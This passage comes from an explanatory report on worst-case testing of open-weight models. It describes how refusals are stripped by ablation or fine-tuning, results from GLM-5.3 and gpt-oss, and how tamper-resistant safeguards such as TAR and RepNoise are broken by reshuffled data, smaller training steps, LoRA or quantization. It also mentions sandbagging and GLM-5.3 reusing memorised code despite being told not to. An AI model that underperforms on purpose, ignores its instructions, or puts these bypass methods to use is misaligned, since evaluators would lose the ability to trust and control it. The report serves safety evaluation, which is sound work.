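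Tom's Hardware reports that before the edit, GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models. Afterwards, according to ITmedia, it refused about 3 per cent of requests on JailbreakBench, 2 per cent on HarmBench and 12 per cent on StrongREJECT. Tom's Hardware gives a single figure of 6 per cent for GLM-5.3, which matches the average of those three, and 14 per cent for Flash. The rates may differ between tests because ablation removes some kinds of refusal more completely than others, but the tests also differ in their questions and scoring.

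The edit did little damage to the model's capabilities. ITmedia reports that the standard and altered versions performed equally well on tests of scientific ability, and that the altered version scored only a few per cent lower on some of the cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic also tested how well GLM-5.3 could write exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. It compared the results with those of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had restricted access to because of its hacking ability. On ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in part of the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Chance could easily produce a gap of six if the attempts were independent. On an internal test of 100 tasks in which the model had to take control of a running program, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 per cent and Mythos Preview in 6 per cent.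 Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that the earlier GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in none. Tom's Hardware reports the same for two other open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

Researchers also worked alongside the models. With their help, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. Flash combined publicly known flaws into a working exploit after 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing, which would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. These sessions are better evidence of what a skilled person can do with the models than of what a beginner could do, because the experts chose the targets and could recognise a promising result.

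An attacker might not need ablation. Prompting alone led the unmodified GLM-5.3 to take part in harmful work in 64 to 92 per cent of Anthropic's simulated tests, and the altered version did so in all of them. ITmedia cautions that these figures come from different test conditions, so they aren't directly comparable. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. That comparison covers Claude as customers use it and does not show that its refusals would remain after ablation, which nobody outside Anthropic can attempt without the weights.

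The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, was one of two outside organisations that also examined GLM-5.3. Its assessment, published on 17 September, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity released up to then and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American models, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. This fits fairly well with Anthropic's results, in which GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had announced about four months before Z.ai released GLM-5.3.

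The security research firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate and different assessment. The Straits Times adds that GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks. The refusals it showed on lists of harmful requests therefore seem to have done little to limit its use for hacking, and removing them may matter more for other kinds of misuse.

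In July, NIST (2026) found that the earlier GLM-5.2 may be more resistant to prompt-based attacks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. It noted, however, that this resistance does not protect a copy that users run themselves.

### The cost today and the spread of altered models

Running an altered GLM-5.3 adds to the $4,400. Tom's Hardware estimates that running it at a practical speed would take eight Nvidia H200 processors, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy or about $30 an hour to rent. At 100 tokens a second, generating 100 million tokens would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422. Tom's Hardware suggests this expense may be the biggest obstacle for attackers. But the estimate assumes the machine produces one stream of text at a time, and servers of this kind normally handle many requests at once, which lowers the cost per token considerably.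 The $20.40 exploit also used the smaller Flash model, at a commercial service's prices.

Most people who want a model without refusals can download one that someone else has altered. Tom's Hardware reports that these "abliterated" models are common on Hugging Face. It says their main purpose is to help security staff simulate attacks, but notes that real attackers can use them too. For anyone estimating an attack budget, removing refusals from a popular model soon requires no more than a download. Developers have tried to train safeguards that resist removal, and testing those requires a larger budget and more varied attacks.

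### How removal goes wrong

Removing a model's refusals can damage the model, leave some refusals in place, or produce answers that look helpful but are worthless. Each of these problems either makes the model seem less dangerous than it is or leads a careless tester to overstate the danger, so testers have to check for all three before drawing conclusions from an altered copy.

Ablation damages a model because deleting a direction also deletes whatever else the model represents along it. The loss is usually small. In a space with 8,192 dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, with a typical overlap of about 0.01, so ablating the refusal direction r removes almost nothing from a random direction. However, a model's concepts do not lie in random directions, and some useful ones may overlap more with r. Fine-tuning can also damage the model when the examples are few or badly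 written, because the model learns their faults along with their compliance.

To detect the damage, testers give both versions the same harmless questions and compare the answers question by question. Suppose the original gets 800 out of 1,000 right and the altered model gets 785, newly failing 40 questions and newly succeeding on 25. Only those 65 questions provide evidence of a change, and chance alone would typically produce a net difference of about 8 (the square root of 65). The net loss of 15 is suggestive but falls just short of the usual standard of evidence. Testers also need questions from the field they are worried about, because a model could keep its average score on general knowledge and still get worse at chemistry.

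Leftover refusals are hard to count accurately. The simplest method is to search answers for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", but this misses refusals in unusual words and wrongly counts compliant answers that open with an apology. Arditi and colleagues used a phrase search but acknowledged its limits, and also ran Meta's Llama Guard 2, a program that classified the answers as safe or unsafe. Scoring errors matter most when refusals are rare. If an altered model refuses 2 per cent of requests, and the scoring program misclassifies 4 per cent of the model's compliant answers as refusals, the measured rate will be about 6 per cent, most of it error.

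*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* (2025) measures how the choice of scoring program affects the results. The researchers gave 20 systems 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts each, before and after ablation, and had several programs classify the answers. They then checked the programs against human labels on a small sample. The harmless prompts help distinguish models that refuse only dangerous requests from those that refuse harmless ones too. However, 50 harmful prompts are too few to rule out occasional refusals. If a model refuses none of them, its true refusal rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent. Testers who suspect that refusals survive in one category need a separate, larger set of prompts for it.

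A model is less likely to refuse a question when it has to answer with a single letter, according to *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, which examined WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge useful for making weapons. An unmodified model can therefore do well on such a test and still decline to explain the same material in full. If a tester compared the original and altered models only on multiple-choice questions, removing refusals might appear to have changed nothing.

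Fluent but useless answers are the easiest failure to overlook, because both kinds of automatic check can miss them. In an example from Arditi and colleagues, the edited Llama 3 8B agrees to write a defamatory article about a US president and produces one with a shocking headline and a confident tone, but leaves a blank where the president's name should be. A program that checks for refusals finds none, and one that checks for harmful content may well classify the article as harmful. A technical answer can similarly use the right vocabulary but omit a crucial step or get it wrong. The researchers also capped each answer at 512 tokens, or fewer than 400 words, which is too short to show whether a model can complete a long task.

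The best check is a task whose outcome a computer can verify. The ExploitBench results are stronger evidence than any refusal rate because an exploit either works in the test environment or fails, however well the model describes it. Such checks are rare in biology and chemistry, because nobody should carry out a dangerous procedure to see whether the instructions work. Testers in these fields either rely on experts to grade the answers or set harmless tasks that require the same skills.

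Harmless tasks also help explain why an altered model fails at a dangerous one. If the original model can do the harmless version and the altered model can't, removing the refusals probably damaged the model. If both can do the harmless version but the altered model still answers the dangerous one poorly, some refusal may remain, or the model may never have learned the dangerous details. If neither can do the harmless version, the model probably lacks the skill. To find out whether an attacker could add it, a tester has to train the copy further.

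## Measuring the most a modified copy can do

An attacker who has stopped a model from refusing can also give it a web browser and other software, let it attempt a task many times, or train it further on examples from a dangerous field. Worst-case fine-tuning is meant to find out how much the model could do after those steps.

Further training can make a model much more capable. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model shares its base model with GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Its scores on tests of exploiting software flaws more than doubled, and the company wrote that hacking ability had developed faster than it expected. Few attackers have the staff, data and computers of a leading developer, so most would improve a model less.

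### What testers decide in advance

Testers begin by choosing which kind of attacker to simulate. An amateur may only download an altered model, a criminal group can hire an engineer to train one, and a state could repeat much of the developer's work. This choice largely determines the attack budget, which should cover expertise and training examples as well as computing, because finding a biologist who can write good training questions is much harder than renting a processor.

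Testers also have to choose which harm to test for, because training a model for biology takes different examples and tests from training it for hacking, and may not improve its hacking at all. The user's skill matters too. A model that saves an expert a week of work may be useless to a novice who can't tell when it is wrong.

Testers need a baseline to interpret a score. Human experts provide an absolute standard, while other open-weight models help show the marginal risk. For a fair comparison, testers would have to fine-tune those models in the same way, which multiplies the work.

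Last, testers need a rule for when to stop training. They can stop once the score on a set of practice questions no longer rises, but they should keep those questions separate from the final test. Suppose ten saved versions of a model can each answer half of all possible questions, and testers try every version on 100 of them. Chance typically moves each score by about 5 points, so if the errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 58 per cent. Reporting that score as the maximum would overstate the model's ability by about 8 points.

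### The safety gap

The cheapest measurement skips the extra training and compares a model with and without its refusals. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, presented software for this from the research organisation FAR.AI. It estimates a model's usable dangerous capability by multiplying two rates:

$$E = a \times c$$

Here a is the model's accuracy on questions about a dangerous field, and c is its rate of compliance with dangerous requests. The safety gap is the change in E when someone removes the safeguards:

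$$\text{gap} = a_{\text{after}}\,c_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{before}}\,c_{\text{before}}$$

In an invented example, a model has an accuracy of 60 per cent and complies with 5 per cent of dangerous requests, so E is 0.60 × 0.05, or 3 per cent. Removing its refusals lowers accuracy slightly, to 58 per cent, but raises compliance to 95 per cent. E is now 0.58 × 0.95, or about 55 per cent, and the gap is 52 percentage points.

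The toolkit measures the accuracy and compliance rates with different questions. For accuracy, it uses WMDP, the multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge, and takes whichever of the four letters the model assigns the highest probability, even if the model would normally have refused to answer. For compliance, it uses 1,111 open-ended questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and a separate program judges whether the model complied. The researchers published no answers to these questions because a set of correct answers would itself be dangerous.

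The product can be too high, because a model may know the answers to harmless questions but not to dangerous ones, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge. Guessing also inflates it. A model that knows nothing will still get about 25 per cent on a test with four options per question, so with 95 per cent compliance its E would be 24 per cent. The standard correction is to subtract 25 points from the accuracy and divide by 0.75. In the earlier example, this lowers the final E from 55 to 42 per cent.

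The researchers tested five Llama-3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and five Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They removed refusals by directional ablation or by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. The largest Llama was too large to run with the toolkit on their eight processors, so they fine-tuned a compressed version separately and could not ablate it.

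Before their refusals were removed, the models typically complied with fewer than 5 per cent of the dangerous requests, although Llama 3.3 70B complied considerably more often. Afterwards, compliance reached as much as 95 per cent. Accuracy on the biology questions hardly changed. It depended mainly on model size, rising from about 55 per cent for the smallest Llama to about 85 per cent for the largest. The safety gap therefore widened with size in both families. For example, if every Llama complied with 90 per cent of requests after removal, E would be about 50 per cent for the smallest model and 77 per cent for the largest. Before removal, most of the models scored below 5 per cent whatever their size, so a test of the released versions would not have shown the trend.

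The formula leaves out the quality of longer answers. On 100 harmless trivia questions, a judging program typically rated the fine-tuned models' answers 10 to 30 points lower than the original models' answers, with smaller losses in larger models. Ablation caused almost no loss. The results come from only two model families with ordinary refusal training, and they may not hold for models with stronger safeguards.

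### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI removed refusals from copies of the model and tried to add dangerous skills, fine-tuning one copy for biology and another for hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The company wanted to know whether an attacker could bring the model to "High" capability, a level in its policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

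They assumed an attacker with expertise in machine learning, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of several million dollars. This attacker could do a lot of further training but not build a similar model from scratch. The attacker's computing budget may be close to the computing cost of training such a model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 2.1 million processor-hours for training the larger model, which would cost $4.2 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Such an attacker would mostly lack a developer's data and experience.

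The researchers mainly used reinforcement learning. They first rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

#### Biology

For the biology version, they trained the model to search the web while reasoning, because browsing had greatly improved results in OpenAI's earlier work. The training material included public and in-house biology questions, some of which a novice would not have had the expertise to assemble. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the researchers also made exercises for that skill.

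Four tests compared the result with human experts:

| Test | Expert standard | Result after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on creating biological threats | 20% | Above the standard |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on and little-known knowledge | 80% for the experts' most common answers, 63% for a strong individual expert | Between the two |
| Finding errors in published procedures (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Below the standard |
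| Finding errors in unpublished procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | Below the standard |

The released model scored zero on the long written answers because it refused every question. Much of the improvement there came from removing refusals, but the model also gained ability during training.

The main closed model used for comparison was OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below High. Wallace and colleagues report that the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on the multiple-choice test and did worse on the other three. But the model card puts o3 first on the multiple-choice test too. The two documents used slightly different versions of gpt-oss, which may explain the discrepancy, and a one-point difference could be due to chance. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on these and 3 to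 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest open-weight model, but often by a small margin. It was level with Kimi K2 on the multiple-choice questions and slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 on ProtocolQA. On the long written answers, its differences from those two models and from Qwen 3 Thinking could be due to chance. Its only clear lead was on TroubleshootingBench, where the unmodified gpt-oss also led. OpenAI did not fine-tune the other models for biology, so their maximum scores were probably higher than those measured, and gpt-oss's real lead smaller.

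#### Hacking

The researchers trained the hacking version on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. They gave it a command line, common security tools and a browser, but blocked websites with published solutions. They used a separate set of challenges to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

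The training made little difference. On the professional challenges, the score rose by less than the margin of error and ended 3 points below o3's. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without help. The unmodified gpt-oss had never refused a task in these tests, so training could not improve the results by removing refusals. Browsing helped the fine-tuned version make progress only 4 per cent of the time. Most failures occurred because the model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools or abandoned promising approaches too early, rather than because of gaps in security knowledge.

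The researchers also tried training on successful solutions from another model and having gpt-oss choose the best of several possible next steps. None of these methods added more than four points. More attempts would help, but with diminishing returns, which they described with the formula

$$P(k) = 1 - (1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

where P(k) is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, p is the chance of success in a single attempt, and α shows how independent the attempts are. If p is 0.2 and the attempts are fully independent, α is 1 and twelve attempts succeed at least once 93 per cent of the time. A model tends to repeat its mistakes, however, so α is usually lower. At 0.5, twelve attempts are worth only about three and a half independent ones, and the chance drops to 54 per cent.

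Wallace and colleagues fitted the formula to their results and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. An attacker searching downloaded code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live network would probably attract attention long before then.

### OpenAI's conclusion and the outside review

OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either field. The company also judged that releasing the model would add little to what other open-weight models could already do in biology, and it published the weights.

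METR (2025), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had reviewed the method before the release. It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported acting on nine, including more training on laboratory errors and a check of ProtocolQA, which had overestimated performance in an earlier version. OpenAI limited the review to changes it could make within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. It removed a reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request but said its conclusions had not changed.

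METR's main remaining concern was the definition of High. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them or explain the reasons for them. This matters because the argument for release relied heavily on o3 being below High. METR described o3 as close to that level, since it had beaten the expert standard on three of four earlier biology tests and fallen short only on ProtocolQA. o3 later fell short on a second test, TroubleshootingBench. An outsider can confirm from the published results that gpt-oss was about as capable as o3 or somewhat less so, but cannot check how far o3 was below High.

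METR also pointed out that the study left out attackers who use a model someone else has retrained. A biology company with more money than the study's assumed attacker might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish the result. Someone else could then misuse the model's new skills without paying for the retraining.

### How far later models have moved

Open-weight models have since surpassed o3, at least in hacking. The US government's CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released eight months after o3. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

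The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, but matched only the older Opus 4.5 on longer attacks against simulated networks. AISI estimated that the best open-weight model was 4 to 7 months behind the closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months in its earlier tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of hacking ability to estimate a longer lag for GLM-5.3 than CAISI's four months. The estimates come from different tests, so they don't show whether the gap widened over the summer.

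Irregular based its 13 simulated attacks on real incidents. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, GLM-5.3 had to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from failures. In the three scenarios it completed, it started from a single compromised application and reached internal services, coordinated several machines and repaired its own scripts when they broke. Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to complete any of Irregular's scenarios, in August 2026, two months before the GLM-5.3 results. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the leading closed model in a separate assessment, completed 12 out of 12.

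These networks differ from the five in OpenAI's study, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Irregular used the official GLM-5.3 weights, without ablation or extra training, so its result is a starting point for a worst-case test. Finding that a new model is no better than o3 would provide little information about its marginal risk today.

Better open-weight models also make it easier for the next release to pass a comparison with them. If ten successive releases each improve on the best open-weight model by 2 points, the total increase is 20 points, even though each release adds only a little. Wallace and colleagues warned about this and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

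### Why the measured maximum can be too low

Every worst-case test is limited by what the testers thought to try. In OpenAI's study, for example, the hacking exercises included no newly discovered flaws in real software, and the model worked with fairly simple tools. The researchers also did not put back the documents OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data.

The *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and keeps track of its work, can matter as much as the training. Iozzo, in *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, found that open-weight models trailed Anthropic's Opus at finding bugs in harder software, but that a good harness closed most of the gap. Attackers can also do more by combining models, and a developer who tests only its own model will miss this gain. Lebovic (2026), in *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight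 hacking capabilities*, found that DeepSeek v4 Pro on its own was weaker than GLM 5.1, but that using both increased what open-weight models could do because the two approached targets differently.

An attacker can even improve a copy by training it on the outputs of a closed model with working safeguards. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models on harmless chemistry procedures written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and all four became substantially better at tasks related to chemical weapons. Training on textbooks or on the models' own answers helped little and sometimes made them worse.

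The researchers measured how much of the gap the training closed between the open-weight model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the newer Claude 4 Opus as the teacher, Llama 3.3 70B closed 71 per cent of that gap. If the two models had started at 20 and 60 points, for instance, Llama would have risen to about 48. Llama's starting weights were the same with either teacher, so a maximum measured on release day can be out of date within months, even if nobody releases another open-weight model.

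Testers can also miss an ability if they make too few attempts. OpenAI ran each simulated network attack 30 times. Thirty failures out of 30 are compatible with a success rate of almost 10 per cent per attempt. At a 5 per cent success rate, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

A model may also underperform on purpose (*sandbagging*), for example by giving wrong answers when it recognises a test of dangerous skills. Fine-tuning on correct answers is a useful check because it rewards the model for answering as well as it can. If a few examples greatly improve its answers to unrelated questions from the same field, the model probably had the ability already. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning brought out harmful capabilities in models that had seemed relatively safe.

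Reinforcement learning is a weaker check because it can only reinforce successes that occur. If a sandbagging model solves a task once in 10,000 attempts and testers run 100 attempts, the chance of getting even one success to reward is about 1 per cent. Testers can get around this by first training the model on a few correct solutions from people or another model.

### Why it can be too high

A test can also overstate a model's ability if the model has seen the answers before. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In an AI-assisted review of the transcripts, code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs examined. A model that remembers the original code can compare it with the altered version, which is much easier than recognising a flaw in unfamiliar code.

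In some runs the remembered code provided an early clue, but in others it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached, so the finding doesn't make 80 per cent of the successes worthless. It also comes from a different test from the 13 simulated attacks, so it gives no direct reason to discount those. It does make the bug-finding results a poor guide to how well the model would find unknown flaws, because when a flaw has been in a program from the start, there is no clean version to remember.

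Cutting off internet access does not help, because the memory is in the weights. Forbidding the model to use it may not help either. In separate tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory, but it repeatedly reproduced code word for word and used it to reach correct answers. Irregular has also seen closed models use remembered code in bug-finding tests. Testers who check only the final answers would miss this, so they also need to read the model's reasoning and actions.

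The more reliable solution is to test on material that the model cannot have seen. For TroubleshootingBench, biologists wrote down procedures they had used themselves and could not find online. To test hacking, the Israeli security firm A Security built new web applications with planted flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reported in November 2026 that GLM-5.3 found 86 per cent of the flaws per run, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 93 per cent.

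High scores on new targets are good evidence that these models can do more than recall old answers. However, A Security gave each model 100 leads to follow and ran it inside the firm's own four-agent system, so the test did not measure how well a model finds flaws without that help. Such a test also becomes less useful once its targets are public, because developers may train later models on them.

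## Testing safeguards trained to resist tampering

Ordinary refusal training is easy to undo, so researchers have tried to train safeguards that stay in place when someone changes the weights. Several teams have reported success, but independent testers have since broken many of these defences, sometimes just by reordering the attacker's training examples.

### What a claim of resistance has to state

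No safeguard can survive every change to a model, because someone with enough data and computing power could retrain the model completely. A claim of tamper resistance is therefore useful only if it specifies limits. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares such a claim to the rating of a safe. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but it doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts.

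A team that claims a model's safeguards resist tampering has to name the attacks the claim covers, since a defence against fine-tuning may do nothing against directional ablation. The team also has to give the attack budget, often counted in training steps, each of which updates the weights once using a batch of examples. It has to state how much general ability the attacker must preserve, because a model that complies with every request but can no longer reason is of little use. Finally, it has to give the score at which a safeguard counts as broken, because otherwise it could present a partial failure as a partial success.

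In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) presented a well-known defence called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) and stated most of these limits. Their attacker can fine-tune for about 500 steps but cannot use a large fraction of the computing that pretraining took, since anyone with that much might as well train a new model. They excluded attacks that use only prompts. They required the model to still do well on safety tests after a broad range of strong attacks, but did not define the point at which the safeguard would count as broken.

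### Unlearning and what comes back

Unlearning uses two collections of text, a *forget set* on the dangerous subject and a *retain set* of everything the model should still know. The simplest method trains the model normally on the retain set and in reverse on the forget set, changing the weights to make the forget set's text less likely.

Other methods also scramble the model's activations. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, proposed a method, RepNoise, that minimises

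$$L = L_{\text{retain}} - \alpha L_{\text{forget}} + \beta L_{\text{noise}}$$

The first term is the model's error on ordinary text. The second is its error on harmful answers, which training increases because of the minus sign. The third measures how far the activations for harmful text are from random noise, so reducing it leaves later layers with less information to use. The constants α and β set the relative weights of the terms.

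A model that scores low after unlearning may still have the knowledge in its weights. Deeb and Roger (2024) devised a test for this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They fine-tuned a model on some of the facts it should have lost, then asked it about the rest. As *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* explains, the fine-tuning should make the model try to answer. If the facts are independent of one another and the weights no longer contain them, the model should still fail on the facts left out of the fine-tuning.

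The result is a *recovery rate*:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning}}$$

Both accuracies are for the held-out facts. If the original model answers 70 per cent correctly and the unlearned one 62 per cent, the rate is 89 per cent. On a test with four options per question, even a model that had lost every fact would get 25 per cent by guessing, for a rate of 36 per cent in this example. For facts learned in pretraining, Deeb and Roger found rates above 88 per cent with every method they tested, and concluded that unlearning had hidden most of the information without removing it. Stronger unlearning seriously damaged the model's other abilities and still did not solve the problem.

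An unlearned model can also regain knowledge without any further training. *Quantization* compresses a model by rounding its weights so that each takes up fewer bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, and compression then rounds to the nearest tenth. Both the original and the altered weight become 0.5, which erases the change. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* found that several compression techniques brought back knowledge that models had supposedly unlearned. The paper's main hypothesis is that rounding erases the changes because developers keep them small to protect the model's other abilities. A user could therefore undo the safeguard by accident when compressing a model to fit on a cheap graphics card.

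Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) report in *From Dormant to Deleted* that the distance between a model's weights before and after unlearning helps predict how well the model resists relearning. They used this finding to design unlearning methods that resist relearning better.

Recovery tests can also overstate how much knowledge a model has kept. Feng, Xu and colleagues show in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests give the model substantial new information, so it may be learning the subject during the test instead of remembering it. Deeb and Roger's held-out facts guard against this. In *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, only 40 to 47 per cent of the recovered answers to multiple-choice questions about weapons-related knowledge seemed genuine, while the others came with contradictory reasoning or broken text. A high recovery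 rate is good evidence that unlearning failed to delete the facts, but an attacker may not be able to use all of them.

### Training against a simulated attacker

TAR adds a second stage to unlearning. The first stage scrambles the activations for dangerous text, much as RepNoise does. In the second, the training software repeatedly attacks the model and adjusts it to make the next attack less successful.

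Each round begins with the model's current weights, θ. The software fine-tunes the model on dangerous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would, and checks how well the attacked version handles other text on the same subject. It then returns to θ and changes those starting weights so that the same attack would have worked less well. It also trains on the retain set and keeps the model's activations for that text close to their earlier values. For the version that removes weapons-related knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 such rounds. The complete objective is

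$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The expectation, E, is an average over simulated attacks. L_TR is low when the attack has failed, and the two λ constants balance resistance to tampering against general ability.

Calculating exactly how a change in the starting weights θ would affect the result of 64 further updates takes too much memory. TAR therefore writes the attacked weights as θ + Δ, where Δ is the attacker's total change, and treats Δ as if it did not depend on θ. It can then calculate the gradient at the attacked weights and apply it directly to θ.

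The results depended on the choice of L_TR. When the researchers rewarded a large error on the attacker's text, the error rose sharply during the first few attack steps and then quickly fell again. Rewarding *entropy*, which is highest when the model spreads its predictions evenly over the whole vocabulary, worked better, and the simulated attacks eventually failed at every step.

TAR's developers tested it on Llama 3 8B with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives percentage accuracy on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge. Guessing scores 25. LLMU is an earlier unlearning method.

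| Subject | No defence | TAR before attack | TAR after attack, average | LLMU after attack, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 61.3 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 44.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 41.3 |

TAR lowered accuracy on general-knowledge questions by an average of 10.6 points. Legitimate users could still adapt the model: fine-tuning it on economics texts raised its economics score by 5 points without restoring much dangerous knowledge. A separate version of TAR that protected refusals did less well. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 72.5 per cent for ordinary refusal training.

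A later design, SEAM, tries to make an attack damage the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, explain how it uses gradients. Let g_h be the gradient of the model's error on harmful answers and g_b the gradient of its error on ordinary ones. An attacker takes a small step of size η against g_h, which changes the ordinary error by approximately

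$$-\eta\, g_h \cdot g_b = -\eta\,\|g_h\|\,\|g_b\|\cos\varphi$$

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. SEAM trains the model until the gradients point in nearly opposite directions, so that cos φ is close to −1. The change is then positive, and each step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else.

### Small changes to the same attack

Qi and colleagues re-examined RepNoise and TAR using their developers' published models and code. The original RepNoise test used the attacker's examples in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates (which set the size of the training steps), the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as the same model without the defence.

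Rosati and colleagues had noticed this sensitivity themselves. The random seed is the number that determines the shuffling and other chance events. RepNoise withstood every learning rate that left the model able to write properly with one seed, but failed at a lower learning rate with another. They had used the standard seed throughout and did not report an average over several.

Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, reported that two of three particular attacks failed completely and that the third raised biology accuracy to about 45 per cent. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the most successful run of each raised accuracy above 60 per cent. Tamirisa and colleagues later found that their software had overridden their chosen random seeds, so the test attacks used examples in the same order as the simulated attacks in training. The first version of their paper had claimed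 that TAR resisted 5,000 steps of attack. After correcting the error, they reported that it held up reliably for 500 steps but gave variable results at 1,000.

The new tests also suggested that TAR worked because the first steps of an attack produce enormous gradients, which can change the weights so much that the attack fails. An attacker can avoid this by starting with smaller steps, a routine way to stabilise training. With that change, the attack recovered most of the biology score in almost every run and took no extra computing. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing, also largely defeated TAR. The original paper had reported this, but LoRA accounted for only two of its 28 attacks. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 27 per cent and two restored it to 70, the average would be only 30 per cent, even though an attacker could choose one of the two that worked.

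Further checks cast doubt on whether the models had forgotten anything. Fine-tuning RepNoise on 100 harmless examples restored most of its harmful answers. TAR regained much of its biology score after training on the retain set, which should not have taught it any of the missing material. Putting the questions in Llama's normal chat format raised the first TAR model's accuracy from about 25 per cent to over 45 per cent. Its developers traced that weakness to biology texts mistakenly included in the retain set, and a corrected model no longer had it.

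The corrected model also often answered elementary questions, such as "What is microbiology?", with nonsense. Its score on school mathematics problems fell from 74.4 to 4.8 per cent, and it complied with more harmful requests on other subjects than the original Llama did. The general-knowledge test in the TAR paper had shown a much smaller loss because it only required the model to choose among four answers.

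Such weak evidence still appears in new work. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) trained and tested the same defence twice with identical settings. After an attack, the model refused 20 per cent of harmful requests in one run and 40 per cent in the other. That gap is only two responses out of ten, but it is about as large as several of the differences between competing methods in the same paper. The paper acknowledges this and lists a larger test set and repeated runs as the first improvements to make.

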